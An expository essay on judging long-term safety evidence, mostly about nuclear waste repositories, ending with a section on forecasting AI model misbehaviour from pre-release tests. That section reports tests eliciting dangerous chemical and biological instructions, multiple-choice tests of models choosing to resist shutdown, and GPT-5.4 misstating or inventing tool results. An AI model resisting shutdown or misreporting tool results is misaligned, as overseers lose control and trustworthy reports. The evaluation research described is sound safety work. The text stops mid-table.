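Short tests can provide strong evidence against a long-term safety claim. Shrader-Frechette describes experiments in which every container made of the planned material cracked within a year, in groundwater and volcanic rock at 200 degrees Celsius, the temperature that engineers expected close to the waste. A year without cracks would have been weak evidence about the next 999 years, but the cracks were strong evidence against that material at that temperature. The designers could replace the material, and the DOE still expected its containers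 to last between 300 and 1,000 years, presumably after improving them.

### Bomb fallout at Yucca Mountain

A long dispute over chlorine-36 at Yucca Mountain shows how hard it can be to establish that a measurement really conflicts with a model. The repository would have been in rock above the water table, so its safety depended partly on how quickly water seeps down from the surface. A porous layer of volcanic tuff lies above the repository level. Water takes far longer than fifty years to soak through the pores of this layer, but it might pass much faster along a fault.

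Nuclear weapons tests had unintentionally provided a way to find out how quickly water could reach repository depth. In the 1950s and early 1960s, thermonuclear explosions in the Pacific released large amounts of chlorine-36, a radioactive form of chlorine with a half-life of about 300,000 years. It reached the ground in rain and dust and then moved with the water. If it turned up at repository depth, some water must have got there within about fifty years, which is longer than most planned experiments run.

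Chlorine-36 also occurs naturally, so the evidence is the ratio of chlorine-36 to all chlorine. The U.S. Geological Survey's *Chlorine-36 Validation Study at Yucca Mountain, Nevada* (2006) gives these values:

| Source of the chlorine | Chlorine-36 atoms per 10¹⁵ chlorine atoms |
|---|---|
| The rock itself | About 40 |
| Rain during the last 10,000 years | About 500 |
| Rain late in the last ice age | About 900 on average, up to 1,100 |
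| Rain and soil water with bomb fallout | 1,000–100,000 |

Scientists at Los Alamos National Laboratory counted a ratio above 1,250 as a sign of bomb fallout, because they had calculated that figure as the upper limit of the normal range of background samples. In the late 1990s, they crushed rock from the walls of an 8-kilometre exploratory tunnel, soaked the salts out in water and measured the ratio. Of 288 samples, 37 exceeded the threshold, which implied that small amounts of water had travelled 200 to 300 metres down through the rock since the bomb tests.

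The scientists mostly looked where they expected to find fast paths. They took 234 samples from features such as faults and fractures, and 35 of these (15 per cent) were above the threshold. They took the other 54 at regular intervals of 100 or 200 metres, whatever the rock looked like, and only two (4 per cent) were above it. The overall figure of 37 samples, or 13 per cent, is therefore not an estimate of how much of the mountain has fast paths.

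The finding conflicted with the idea that all the water seeps slowly through the porous layer. Modellers explained it by including faults that cut through the layer and let some water pass quickly. A statistical analysis found that high ratios were strongly associated with such faults, which supported this explanation. A 1998 peer review also found that bomb fallout was the only plausible explanation at the time. The reviewers saw no obvious sign of contamination but had not examined that possibility in detail.

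There was some reason to worry about contamination. Rock cuttings from an earlier borehole, drilled from the surface, had given ratios of up to 27,040, higher than fallout could easily explain. Solid core from the same depths gave much lower values, between 1,152 and 7,937. The drilling equipment had previously been used near a test site for nuclear rockets, where the soil had ratios of up to 227,102. The Los Alamos scientists concluded that the core still showed bomb fallout, even if the cuttings had been contaminated.

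### Fifty new boreholes

Because fast paths would matter for safety, the DOE asked the Geological Survey to check the result. The Survey worked with Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory, a Canadian nuclear laboratory and Los Alamos itself. Its team drilled fifty boreholes from the tunnel, about 5 metres apart, across two fault zones where Los Alamos had found many high ratios. Ten were across the Drill Hole Wash zone and forty across the Sundance zone. The team did not sample the tunnel walls, because workers had washed them and the ventilation might have brought in contaminated dust. Instead, they drilled 4 to 10 metres into the rock without water. They assumed that sampling the same areas in enough detail would produce a similar share of high ratios.

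The first attempt failed because Livermore tumbled the crushed rock in water for seven hours, which released too much of the rock's own chlorine and diluted any fallout. The ratios were between 47 and 248. After a series of experiments, the laboratories agreed to leave the rock undisturbed in water for one hour. With this method, 34 samples from the Sundance fault zone gave ratios between 137 and 615, with an average of 326, all well below 1,250.

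How strongly this counts against the earlier finding depends on how many high ratios the team should have expected. If each sample had a 15 per cent chance of exceeding the threshold, as at the features Los Alamos chose, the chance of finding none in 34 would be about 0.4 per cent. At the 4 per cent rate of the regular samples, it would be about 25 per cent. The higher rate seems more appropriate, since the Survey chose zones with many earlier positives and gave Livermore the most fractured core. But Los Alamos had collected its feature samples to include as much of each fracture surface as possible, and the 60-centimetre lengths of core may have contained more unaffected rock.

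Differences in sampling cannot easily explain the next disagreement. Before the validation study, eight of ten core samples from boreholes at Niche #1, a short side tunnel near the Sundance fault, had exceeded the threshold. Sealed core from the same three boreholes was still in storage, so the Survey and Los Alamos took alternating sections of it. Both crushed their share and soaked it for an hour, and Livermore measured both sets on the same instrument. The Survey's six samples had ratios between 226 and 717. Los Alamos's seven measurements ranged from 1,016 to 8,558, and four exceeded 1,250.

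The laboratories then narrowed down the source of the difference. When they each analyzed part of the same soaking water, their results generally agreed, so the difference did not come from the final chemistry or the measurement. Los Alamos also sent the Survey some core it had already crushed. The Survey soaked it and got a ratio of about 1,180, close to the Los Alamos values and far above all its other results. The high ratio was therefore present before the soaking began. Either the core sections themselves differed, or chlorine-36 had entered the Los Alamos samples during crushing or handling.

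The Survey tested whether its crushing added chlorine by breaking up a block of very pure silicon with the same kind of tools, and found that it added very little. Los Alamos did no such test, but argued that it had cleaned its equipment thoroughly and that water samples left open in its laboratory for up to a week had picked up very little chlorine-36.

Los Alamos found its highest ratios in the finest material, the opposite of what it had seen in earlier samples from the tunnel walls. Contaminated dust might explain this, but nobody showed that it did. The Survey's results were also odd, with an average well below the 500 expected from rain over the last 10,000 years. If chlorine from the rock had lowered the ratios, the samples with more chlorine should have had lower ratios, but they did not.

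### A second tracer

The bomb tests also released tritium, a radioactive form of hydrogen with a half-life of about 12 years. Tritium becomes part of the water. Water that entered the mountain just before the tests should now contain about 0.4 tritium units, while undiluted water from the peak years of 1962 and 1963 should contain hundreds. The Survey extracted water from the new cores to check the chlorine-36 results against tritium.

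The laboratories disagreed about how much tritium proves that some of the water is recent. The Survey chose a threshold of 2.0 units. It had calculated a detection limit of 1.0 from repeated measurements of known samples, then doubled it to avoid missing real cases. A statistical test for outliers gave the same threshold. Los Alamos replied that there were too few repeat measurements, and that the outlier test assumes all the samples vary around one average, which is unlikely in fractured rock. It preferred a threshold of 1.4 units, which identifies recent water in more places.

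In the two fault zones with the new boreholes, tritium readings ranged from less than 0.1 to 2.6 units, with a median of 0.40. The highest reading is weak evidence of recent water, because its uncertainty was 1.0 and the core next to it had a reading of 1.4 with an uncertainty of 1.6. Samples from the tunnel's south ramp, with up to 28.6 units, and from a side tunnel called the Cross Drift, with up to 10.3, were better evidence. Some recent water had therefore reached the tunnels, even by the Survey's stricter threshold, unless the samples had picked up tritium later.

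But high levels of the two tracers mostly turned up in different places. Tritium was often high in the southern part of the main tunnel, where Los Alamos had found no chlorine-36 above the threshold, and mostly low around the Sundance fault, where it had found a lot. One possible reason is that tritium can travel through the rock as water vapour, which chlorine in salts can't do. The tritium results were also hard to repeat. In one borehole in the Cross Drift, one section of core measured 9.8 units and another, less than a metre away, measured below 0.1.

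The Geological Survey concluded that its own work had not confirmed bomb fallout at the Sundance fault, but that new Los Alamos measurements from Niche #1 and the Cross Drift agreed with the earlier ones. It recommended testing for contamination in the field and during crushing, measuring chlorine-36 in the cores with high tritium, and starting an independent study with new samples. A university team then investigated the conflict.

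The original finding conflicted with slow flow, and the validation study conflicted with the original finding. Either result would have been decisive if the scientists had been sure of their samples. Neither shows how much water moves quickly. A performance assessment also needs that amount, because a few fast paths that carry little water may hardly change the dose.

### Plutonium at Maxey Flats

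Maxey Flats, a burial site for low-level radioactive waste in Kentucky, is a well-known example of monitoring that contradicted a prediction. Shrader-Frechette writes that a geologist drilled wells there, found them dry over ten days and concluded that water hardly moved through the rock. The site opened the same year. Others later observed the wells for a year, found water in some of them and concluded that the rock conducts water quite well. The ten dry days were poor evidence for the geologist's conclusion, because a well that fills slowly may look dry at first whether or not water moves easily through the rock.

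People also expected plutonium to stay in place, partly because it tends to stick to minerals. In the popular account, experts promised that the waste would not leave the site for centuries, but plutonium escaped within a few years. Shrader-Frechette gives much the same account and blames policymakers for choosing a theory based only on the shale's low permeability. Geologists at government agencies had warned that water might also move through cracks.

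Her sources support less than this. For the escape, she cites a single unpublished status report by G. Meyer from 1975. For the prediction of centuries, she cites an unpublished consultants' report from the same year, more than a decade after the first study of the site. That report can't have been the basis for opening the site. A review sponsored by the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission found clear evidence only of movement over a short distance.

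Even a short movement of plutonium contradicts the belief that it does not move at all, but does not show that it travelled through the rock to the site boundary. Plutonium found outside the fence could have come through underground fractures or with water running over the surface, and only the underground route would be evidence against the low-permeability theory. To determine which route it took, investigators would need samples from along the path as well as from where the plutonium was found.

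## Evidence that reaches beyond the monitoring window

To estimate how a barrier will change over 100,000 years, engineers can heat a sample so that it ages faster, or study a similar object that has been in the ground for a very long time. Both methods cover periods far longer than a monitoring window, provided that the heated sample or old object changes in the same way as the barrier will.

### Ageing a sample with heat

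Most chemical reactions run faster when they are hot. How much faster depends on the activation energy E, the energy that molecules need in order to react. According to the Arrhenius equation, a test at temperature T₂ speeds up a reaction, compared with service at a lower temperature T₁, by the factor

exp[(E/R) × (1/T₁ − 1/T₂)]

R is the gas constant, 8.314 joules per mole per kelvin, and the temperatures are in kelvin.

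Suppose a laboratory keeps a sample at 363 K (90 °C) for 20 years to find out how it would age at 288 K (15 °C). If E is 50 kilojoules per mole, E/R is about 6,014 K, and the difference between the reciprocals of the two temperatures is 0.000717 per kelvin. The sample therefore ages exp(4.31), or about 75, times as fast as it would at 288 K, so the test represents about 1,500 years of service. If E is 30 kilojoules per mole, the same test represents only about 270 years.

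| Activation energy (kJ/mol) | Acceleration factor | Service time represented by 20 years |
|---|---|---|
| 30 | 13 | 270 years |
| 50 | 75 | 1,500 years |
| 70 | 420 | 8,400 years |
| 99 | 5,100 | 100,000 years |

The laboratory therefore needs to know the activation energy, E, accurately. It can calculate E by comparing reaction rates at two temperatures, but both temperatures have to be high enough for the rates to be measurable. If it uses 343 K and 363 K, it has to extrapolate from a gap of 20 degrees to one of 75. The acceleration factor is then the ratio of the two measured rates raised to the power of about 4.5, so a 20 per cent error in the ratio changes the length of time the test represents by a factor of more than two.

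### When the hot sample ages differently

The calculation holds only if heating speeds up the same mechanism that will dominate in service. Suppose two reactions attack a metal at once. At 363 K, reaction A removes 10 micrometres a year and has an activation energy of 100 kilojoules per mole, while reaction B removes 0.1 micrometres a year and has an activation energy of 20. Reaction B causes only 1 per cent of the loss, so researchers might easily overlook it and apply A's activation energy to the whole loss. They would then predict a loss of about 0.0018 micrometres a year at 288 K.

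Cooling slows reaction A by a factor of about 5,600 but reaction B by a factor of less than six. At 288 K, B therefore removes 0.018 micrometres a year and causes about 90 per cent of the loss. Over 100,000 years, the metal loses about 2 millimetres instead of the predicted 0.18. A further test at 323 K could have revealed the problem, because B would cause about a fifth of the loss at that temperature. But cooler tests take longer to produce a measurable result, and another reaction might become important only at temperatures below that of the coolest test.

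Heat also does not always speed up the step that limits the rate. For copper in a KBS-3 repository, that step will eventually be the arrival of sulphide. A test with hot copper in plenty of sulphide would measure how readily the two react, but it would provide little information about how fast sulphide diffuses through cool clay.

Sometimes heat even slows corrosion. *Durability of Metals From Archaeological Objects, Metal Meteorites, and Native Metals* (Johnson and Francis, 1980) reports that, in experience with dry cooling towers, metals in clean, moist air fared better above the dewpoint, the temperature below which moisture condenses on them. Someone who heated a metal above the dewpoint to speed up its corrosion might slow it instead, and would then predict a very long life by applying the Arrhenius equation to the small loss.

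Studies for Yucca Mountain show how the expected form of corrosion can change with temperature. The waste containers would have stood in air-filled tunnels and had an outer layer of Alloy 22, a corrosion-resistant nickel alloy. King, Kolář and colleagues (2024), in *Review of the Modelling of Corrosion Processes and Lifetime Prediction*, describe how researchers first worried that salts in dust would absorb moisture and form brines that caused localised corrosion, in which chloride attacks small areas of the metal deeply. Researchers then proposed mixtures of three or four salts that could form brines at higher and higher temperatures, up to nearly 200 °C. These brines would contain so much nitrate, which inhibits localised attack, that the concern shifted to uniform thinning of the surface. A test in the hottest brine could therefore measure thinning and miss the localised corrosion that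 might occur in a cooler one.

Because the brine changed along with the temperature, this case does not show that the activation energy of a single reaction changed. The US Department of Energy also doubted that such brines could form at all, and opponents of the repository challenged its arguments. King and colleagues think the idea received too much attention, because grains of three or four different salts would have to touch at the same time.

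They also accept using a short-term corrosion rate over a long period only if engineers can show convincingly that no mechanism could make the rate increase later. For example, a layer of corrosion products may protect the metal underneath, but if the layer flakes off from time to time, fast corrosion begins again. A hot test that ends before the first flaking would underestimate the long-term rate. Heating a sample also cannot reproduce the pressure and meltwater of an ice sheet.

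### Copper, bronze and uranium that have lasted

A natural analogue is an old natural or archaeological system that researchers use as evidence of how a material behaves over long periods. *Natural analogues* (2015), a review of such studies for waste disposal, describes copper sheets that formed naturally at Littleham Cove in Devon, England, in sediment that later became mudstone. The sheets are 99.9 per cent copper and measure up to 16 centimetres across and 4 millimetres thick. They lay in compacted clay, much as a waste canister would.

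Milodowski, Styles and colleagues (2002) studied the copper for SKB in *Alteration of uraniferous and native copper concretions in the Permian mudrocks*. They found that it had corroded early, mainly to cuprite, the copper oxide that also formed in SKB's test at Äspö. It then hardly changed until erosion brought the rock to the surface, probably within the last few thousand years. Between 30 and 80 per cent of the original thickness remains. In the surrounding mudstone, the copper concentration falls to the local background level within about 0.2 millimetres of the sheets, so little copper seems to have moved far.

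Milodowski and colleagues tried to date the copper by measuring the decay of uranium to lead in uranium minerals that had formed along with it. Their 36 analyses gave an age of 1,500 to 1,700 million years, several times that of the rock itself. They concluded that the minerals had been losing lead continuously, which made the method useless here, so they relied on the rock's history instead. The copper sheets had bent and fractured as the sediment compacted, so they must have formed before the rock reached its greatest depth, no later than 176 million years ago.

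The copper at Littleham Cove is strong evidence against general corrosion of copper in wet, compacted clay continuing at a rate like the 0.3 micrometres a year implied by MKG's reading of the Äspö test. At that rate, even a sheet originally 13 millimetres thick, attacked from both sides, would have disappeared in about 22,000 years.

The copper in the mudstone does not show how copper fares if the clay washes away and sulphide-rich water flows past, and it provides no evidence about welds or the effects of heat from spent fuel. The water in the mudstone may also have differed from the groundwater at Forsmark. The early corrosion is another reason for caution. If a sheet now 4 millimetres thick had kept only 30 per cent of its original thickness, it would have lost almost 5 millimetres from each face, nearly a tenth of the thickness of a canister's shell. Nobody knows how long that took, so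 the loss can't be used to calculate a corrosion rate.

A bronze cannon from the Swedish warship Kronan is much younger but has a better-known history. The ship sank in the Baltic in 1676, and a team found the wreck again in 1980. In *A 17th Century Bronze Cannon as Analogue for Radioactive Waste Disposal*, Hallberg, Östlund and Wadsten (1987) compared the cannon with a copper canister. The cannon had stood upright in tightly packed clay soaked with seawater and containing smectite, the family of swelling minerals found in bentonite. Because the cannon passed through several layers of sediment, researchers could compare corrosion in layers with more and less oxygen.

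The cannon is therefore evidence of how a copper alloy corrodes in clay while some oxygen is present. Milodowski and colleagues note that its surroundings were probably more oxidising than a repository will be, so it is less useful for the later period, when sulphide controls the corrosion. The comparison is also limited because bronze contains tin and three centuries is only 0.3 per cent of 100,000 years.

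The uranium ore at Cigar Lake in Canada provides evidence about the fuel rather than the canister. Much of the ore is uraninite, a mineral with the same basic composition and crystal structure as the uranium dioxide in spent fuel. According to *Natural analogues*, the uraninite there is about 1.3 billion years old. Hot water dissolved a little of it early on and turned some into another uranium mineral, but researchers found no sign that oxidation is dissolving it today. This supports laboratory results showing that uranium dioxide is essentially stable in water without oxygen, which matters if a canister leaks.

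Cigar Lake does not show how long copper lasts, and its uraninite lacks the high concentrations of fission products in spent fuel. Parts of the ore at Oklo in Gabon once ran as natural nuclear reactors, which produced fission products. But Oklo is fairly close to the surface, where a lot of oxygen-bearing groundwater flows, so researchers have to reconstruct the water's past chemistry before they can apply the findings to a deep repository.

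### Objects that nobody can find

Researchers can study only the objects that still exist. *Ancient metallurgy and nuclear waste containment* (1993) points out that ancient metals are difficult to evaluate because many objects have corroded away or been recycled, and the past conditions around the remaining ones are uncertain. For the ship Kronan, recycling was the larger problem. Nautilus' *Looking Into the Far Future of Earth's First Long-Term Nuclear Waste Vault* reports that divers salvaged more than 60 of the ship's valuable cannons between 1679 and 1686, so most of the guns could not be studied three centuries later.

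Losses to corrosion are more misleading, because they remove the worst cases. Suppose people bury 1,000 copper blades, each 4 millimetres thick. Half lie in mild soil, where each face loses 0.1 micrometres a year, and half in aggressive soil, where each face loses 5 micrometres a year. The blades in aggressive soil are gone after 400 years. An archaeologist who digs 2,000 years after the burial finds 500 blades that have each lost 0.2 millimetres per face, and calculates a corrosion rate of 0.1 micrometres a year. The true average for the two soils is about 2.5 micrometres a year. A blade this thick lasts 2,000 years only if each face loses less than 1 micrometre a year on average, so no surviving blade could give a higher rate, however aggressive some of the soil was.

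The same problem affects a comparison that *Natural analogues* makes for steel canisters. Nagra used ancient iron objects to calculate a maximum corrosion depth of 10 millimetres in 1,000 years, whereas its safety assessment had assumed 29. The review concludes that the assumption was much too pessimistic. But at the assumed rate, an object attacked from both sides would need to be more than 58 millimetres thick for any metal to remain after 1,000 years. Few ancient tools or weapons were that thick, so surviving objects of that age could hardly have shown such a high rate. The review's better argument is that most of the objects lay where at least some oxygen was present and should have corroded faster than steel in an oxygen-free repository.

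Corroded objects don't always vanish. Johnson and Francis describe a bead from Ali Kosh in Iran, made in the seventh millennium BC from copper sheet about 0.4 millimetres thick. All its metal had turned to oxide. A copper pin from Sialk, also in Iran and about two thousand years younger, was in much better condition. The bead is useful because it failed and was still found, but it gives only a minimum corrosion rate, since the metal may have been gone after the first century. If both faces corroded, each lost an average of at least 0.02 micrometres a year.

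Meteorites allow a fairer comparison, because pieces of one meteorite start with similar metal and land at the same time. Johnson and Francis report that some pieces of iron meteorites have weathered very little in an estimated 5,000 to 20,000 years, while others from the same meteorites are badly weathered. The best-preserved pieces fell in dry places, stayed above ground and had little contact with chlorides. We couldn't see how much the surroundings matter from the well-preserved pieces alone.

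A lack of old examples can also mislead people. King and colleagues describe a Canadian review whose members trusted copper containers more than titanium ones, partly because copper had natural and archaeological analogues. According to Johnson and Francis, nobody made pure titanium until 1910. Ancient titanium objects therefore could not exist, however durable the metal is.

The copper at Littleham Cove nearly rules out the rival claim that copper in wet clay always disappears within a million years. It is much weaker evidence against the claim that most copper disappears and a few pieces last, because geologists could find a few sheets whether most copper disappears or most of it lasts. Milodowski and colleagues describe the copper-bearing concretions as very rare, but nobody knows whether few formed or few survived. The sheets show that copper can last, but a repository needs almost all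 its canisters to last.

### Testing a model against an old deposit

Survivorship bias matters less if researchers use a deposit to test a model instead of counting it as a success. William Murphy, in *The Role of Natural Analogs in Geologic Disposal of High-Level Nuclear Waste* (Apps, Bradbury and colleagues, 1993), argues that a model gains support when it correctly predicts the characteristics of a deposit that researchers did not use to calibrate it. The deposit has to match specific predictions, such as which minerals formed and how far a substance spread. The test is most useful when an outcome that contradicted the prediction would also have left a trace.

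The Opalinus Clay at Mont Terri in Switzerland provides a test of this kind. Researchers measured chloride and helium in the clay's pore water and found that their concentrations changed smoothly with depth. Diffusion into the water-bearing limestones above and below would produce this pattern, whereas fast flow along fractures would probably have left a more irregular one. *Natural analogues* reports an excellent fit between the measurements and a model that used diffusion rates from small laboratory samples. The result suggests that those rates also apply to a whole formation over millions of years.

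The modellers chose when water began to flow through each limestone, 6.5 million years ago for the upper one and half a million for the lower, and could check only that these dates were geologically plausible. This freedom makes the fit weaker evidence, as it does for a calibrated groundwater model. Murphy accepts a similar limit, expecting many tests against analogues to be largely qualitative because a deposit only roughly resembles a repository and its initial conditions are hard to establish.

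The mudstone at Littleham Cove also contains uranium-rich nodules, which provide a test of radiation damage. Radiation splits water and produces hydrogen peroxide, which can oxidise nearby minerals. According to a calculation for Milodowski and colleagues' study, a nodule 4 centimetres across could have produced up to 2.5 grams of peroxide in 240 million years. That is enough to oxidise 1.6 grams of pyrite (an iron sulphide), roughly the amount in a typical nodule.

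Milodowski and colleagues found that the sulphides were fresh even where they touched uranium minerals, except where they had been exposed to weather on the beach. They also found no gradual increase in oxidised iron towards the uranium. Survivorship bias can't easily explain this, because oxidised iron would probably have stayed in the rock. The finding suggests most of the peroxide never attacked the minerals. It is only limited evidence about spent fuel, because spent fuel contains far more uranium and is much more radioactive.

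Geological evidence can help assess conditions that nobody has monitored. According to King and colleagues, SKB's 2011 assessment allowed for up to 6 millimetres of copper corrosion by oxygen that glacial meltwater might carry down to the repository. SKB dropped this allowance from its latest assessment because geological evidence indicated that the oxygen would be used up before the water got that deep. This evidence does not show whether the same water could wash away the clay.

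### When several lines of evidence count as one

Laboratory experiments can control the chemistry but can't run for long. A field test such as the one at Äspö has realistic surroundings, but Johansson (2019), in *Corrosion of copper in repository like field tests*, points out that researchers can hardly control the conditions without disturbing them. Natural analogues cover the necessary time but have uncertain histories. SKB gives them a supporting role, and its *Fuel and canister process report, PSAR version* (2022) places them among the additional analyses that come after the calculation of risk.

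If several lines of evidence are independent, their likelihood ratios multiply. Suppose that a heated test, an analogue and a field test are each certain to give a favourable result if the claim is true, and each have a one in three chance of giving one if a rival claim is true. Each favourable result then has a likelihood ratio of 3, so all three together have a ratio of 27 and would raise the probability that the claim is true from 50 to 96 per cent.

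Now suppose that all three rely on the same assumption. If the rival is true, there is a 20 per cent chance that this assumption is wrong in a way that makes every result favourable. Otherwise, each line has a one in six chance of a favourable result. Taken alone, each still has a ratio of 3, because 0.2 + 0.8 × 1/6 is one third. But the probability that all three are favourable under the rival is

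0.2 + 0.8 × (1/6)³ ≈ 0.204

The combined ratio is only 4.9, which raises a 50 per cent probability to 83 per cent. Adding more lines of evidence with the same weakness could not raise the ratio above 5. If the shared assumption alone determined all three results, they would count as one line with a ratio of 3.

King and colleagues describe three computer models of how microbes produce sulphide and how the sulphide moves through clay and corrodes copper. The models treat the reactions differently and use different numerical methods, but their results are broadly similar. This agreement makes a programming or numerical error less likely but, as is often the case when models agree, it would not reveal a process that all three leave out.

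Agreement between earlier and later assessments can be just as limited as evidence. In 1978, the Swedish Corrosion Institute concluded that copper canisters would last more than 100,000 years. Werme, King and colleagues (2004), in *KBS-TR-90 Twenty-five Years On*, report that SKB and its Finnish counterpart Posiva reviewed the question in 2001 and reached the same conclusion. The review added evidence because it drew on more than two decades of new research, but one of its five authors worked at the institute that made the original estimate.

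A shared assumption about the clay is probably more important than shared staff. King and colleagues explain that SKB's earlier assessments treated groundwater as a minor source of sulphide because they assumed that sulphide would diffuse slowly through intact clay. In its 2011 assessment, SKB also considered partly eroded clay and found that some canisters could then fail within a million years. This did not overturn the estimate of 100,000 years, but more studies of copper in intact clay would not have revealed the problem, however closely they agreed. Neither would the copper at Littleham Cove, because the mudstone around it stayed in place.

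## Predicting an AI model's behaviour in use from tests before release

AI developers can test the same model that people will later use, whereas a heated sample or an old sheet of copper can only stand in for a canister. If a developer leaves the model unchanged after testing, the main differences between testing and use are that users send far more requests than testers do and may send them in situations unlike those tested. Researchers at the AI developers Anthropic and OpenAI have worked out a forecasting method for each of these differences.

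### How close a query comes to a bad output

A language model generates its replies partly at random, so it may refuse a request for dangerous instructions 99 times and then provide them when asked again. In *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025) define a query's elicitation probability as the probability that it produces a given kind of bad output. They use these probabilities to forecast how a model will behave when it receives many more queries than the testers tried.

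Testers can measure very small elicitation probabilities if they choose one specific bad sentence in advance. The model computes a probability for each possible next word, and multiplying the probabilities of the words in the chosen sentence gives the probability of the whole sentence, so testers don't have to generate replies until it appears. But this method misses equally dangerous instructions that are worded differently. To include those, testers have to generate many replies to each query and count the bad ones, which takes far more computing.

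Much of the risk in use often comes from the few queries with the highest elicitation probabilities. A sample of 100 queries typically contains one from the worst 1 per cent, and a sample of 100,000 contains one from the worst 0.001 per cent. Jones and colleagues therefore forecast how the highest elicitation probability grows with the number of queries, n:

1. Estimate the elicitation probability p of every test query.
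2. Convert each p into a score, −log(−log p).
3. Take the ten highest scores and fit a straight line to them against log n, where 1/n is the share of test queries that score at least as high.
4. Extend the line to the number of queries expected in use, and convert the resulting score back into a probability.

The score has no upper limit, so the extended line can never give a probability above one. Extreme value theory, the mathematics of the largest values in big samples, gives a reason to expect a straight line. The maximum of many independent draws often follows a Gumbel distribution, and in that case the score that marks off the top 1/n of queries rises in a straight line with log n. Jones and colleagues expected this pattern partly by analogy with the similarly regular way a language model's errors shrink as training grows, but the analogy doesn't prove that the pattern holds. As with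 the Arrhenius equation, the forecast goes wrong if the line bends beyond the measured range.

### An invented case

Suppose a tester measures 1,000 queries. The top 1 per cent have elicitation probabilities of at least one in a million, and the top 0.1 per cent have probabilities of at least one in 10,000. The first two rows of the table show these measurements, and the other two extend the line through them, using natural logarithms.

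| Number of queries | −log p | Score | Probability for the worst query |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 13.82 | −2.63 | 0.0001% |
| 1,000 | 9.21 | −2.22 | 0.01% |
| 10,000 | 6.14 | −1.81 | 0.2% |
| 100,000 | 4.09 | −1.41 | 1.7% |

Each tenfold increase in queries adds about 0.41 to the score, which is the same as dividing −log p by 1.5. The worst of 100,000 queries is forecast to produce the bad output about 1.7 per cent of the time. Extending the probabilities themselves, which rose a hundredfold in the first step, would have given a forecast of 100 per cent by the last row.

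The forecast is sensitive to the measurements. If the probability in the second row were really 3 in 100,000, the last figure would be 0.3 per cent, and at 3 in 10,000 it would be 6 per cent. Fitting the line to ten queries instead of two points reduces this problem but doesn't remove it, because another sample of 1,000 queries would contain a different top ten.

### Why near misses count for more than a clean record

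Now suppose the tester had generated one reply to each of the 1,000 queries and looked for bad outputs. If the line holds for all the riskier queries, the average elicitation probability is about 1.3 in a million, so the test has roughly a 0.13 per cent chance of producing even one bad output. A clean record barely distinguishes this model from a perfectly safe one, and the three-over-n rule gives an upper bound more than 2,000 times the true average. Yet if users send the model 100,000 queries, there is about a 12 per cent chance of at least one bad output, rising to about 74 per cent for a million queries.

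The elicitation probabilities distinguish the two models immediately, because no query to a safe model would have a probability near one in 10,000. Like measuring copper thickness instead of counting breached canisters, this gives the operator a quantity that changes well before the first failure. The comparison isn't perfect, because copper thins over time, while a fixed model stays the same and more queries only expose more of the risks it already has. Jones and colleagues suggest that developers could also track the highest elicitation probability after release, as a warning of how close the model has come to a bad output.

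### How accurate the extrapolations were

Jones and colleagues tested the method on models from 2024. For each of 19 questions about dangerous chemical and biological substances, they had another model write 100,000 queries meant to draw out the answer. When they used 900 queries to forecast the result for the worst query among 90,000, 86 per cent of the forecasts were within a factor of ten of the true value.

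Across all the sample sizes tested, some as small as 100, 72 per cent of the forecasts for the worst query came that close. The average error was 1.7 powers of ten, or a factor of about 50. If both figures cover the same forecasts, the other 28 per cent must have missed by a factor of more than a thousand on average. The average error in the probability itself was below 0.02, so many of these misses probably concerned tiny probabilities, where a large factor makes little practical difference.

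An underestimate is the more dangerous error, since it may lead a developer to release an unsafe model. The forecasts for the worst query were too low 34 per cent of the time. When Jones and colleagues instead fitted a bell curve to the scores of all the test queries, the forecasts were too low 72 per cent of the time, which suggests that typical queries are a poor guide to the worst ones.

The method also worked, though it took more computation, when the researchers generated replies and checked them for useful instructions in any wording. The cases that matter most are those where no test query produced such instructions more than half the time but some query in the larger sample did. In these cases, the forecast gave the correct warning 75 per cent of the time.

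Another experiment tested for misaligned actions, such as choosing to resist a shutdown. The researchers asked the model multiple-choice questions while varying the system prompt, the standing instructions that a business gives a model before its customers use it. The average error in the forecast probability was 0.05, compared with 0.12 for the bell curve. But where no prompt in the test had made the misaligned answer the more likely one, the errors were 0.14 and 0.18, so the advantage was smaller where a developer would most need it. A model's multiple-choice answers may also be a poor guide to what it does in open-ended work.

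In all these results, the larger samples were at most a thousand times the size of the tests, whereas popular models receive billions of queries a day. In the invented case, the same line gives 45 per cent for the worst query in a billion, but a billion queries is a million times the size of the test. Jones and colleagues think the method would extend to such numbers, but checking this directly would be too expensive.

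The second limit is that the method extrapolates to a larger number of queries but assumes they come from the same distribution as the test queries. People who want dangerous instructions will change their approach when one fails, and other users will find new things to do with a model. If real queries include a kind that the testers never sampled, even a straight line describes the wrong set of queries.

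### Replaying real conversations with a new model

Deployment simulation takes its test queries from real use. Williams, Sheahan and colleagues (2026), in *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, a study by OpenAI, describe five steps:

1. Draw a random sample of user messages from recent conversations with the current model. Keep each conversation up to that message and delete the rest.
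2. Generate the next reply with the unreleased model, in an environment as close as possible to the real service.
3. Search these replies automatically for new kinds of misbehaviour.
4. Fix a measurement procedure for each kind of misbehaviour and count how often it occurs. This rate is the forecast.
5. After release, apply the same procedure to real conversations with the new model and compare the rates.

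For step 4, the researchers gave another model, GPT-5 Thinking, written instructions for labelling the last reply in each conversation. Both the forecast and the later score rely on this model's labels. If it overlooks some kind of harassment, both rates will be too low by a similar amount, so they may still match closely. A close match therefore shows that the simulation resembled real use, but it does not show that the labels were correct.

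The study covers the "Thinking" versions of OpenAI's GPT-5 series, which write out a chain of reasoning before they answer. Williams and colleagues analysed about 1.3 million ChatGPT conversations from August 2025 to March 2026. About 700,000 were with GPT-5.4, and about 200,000 each were with GPT-5, GPT-5.1 and GPT-5.2.

The study used only conversations from people who let OpenAI use their data to improve its models. It excluded temporary chats, employees' conversations, conversations with file attachments, and all use of ChatGPT Enterprise, OpenAI's coding product Codex, and the API through which other companies use the models. The results therefore describe ordinary consumer chat and leave out most work in which a model can change files or act for a business.

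### Forecasts for GPT-5.4

On 6 March 2026, Williams and colleagues registered forecasts for 20 kinds of misbehaviour by GPT-5.4. They then made the simulation more realistic and registered new forecasts on 20 April, after GPT-5.4's release. Nobody on the team looked at the production results until the next day, so the final forecasts were blind to the outcome. The forecasts for GPT-5.1 and GPT-5.2 were entirely retrospective.

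The study compares deployment simulation with two simpler methods. One uses OpenAI's "Challenging Prompts", real conversations selected because earlier models had misbehaved in them. The other assumes that each rate will be the same as the previous model's. The table gives some of the results as incidents per 100,000 replies.

| Behaviour | GPT-5.2 in use | Forecast for GPT-5.4 | GPT-5.4 in use |
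|---|---|---|---|
| Misstating or inventing tool results | 65.0 | 198.2 | 206.8 |
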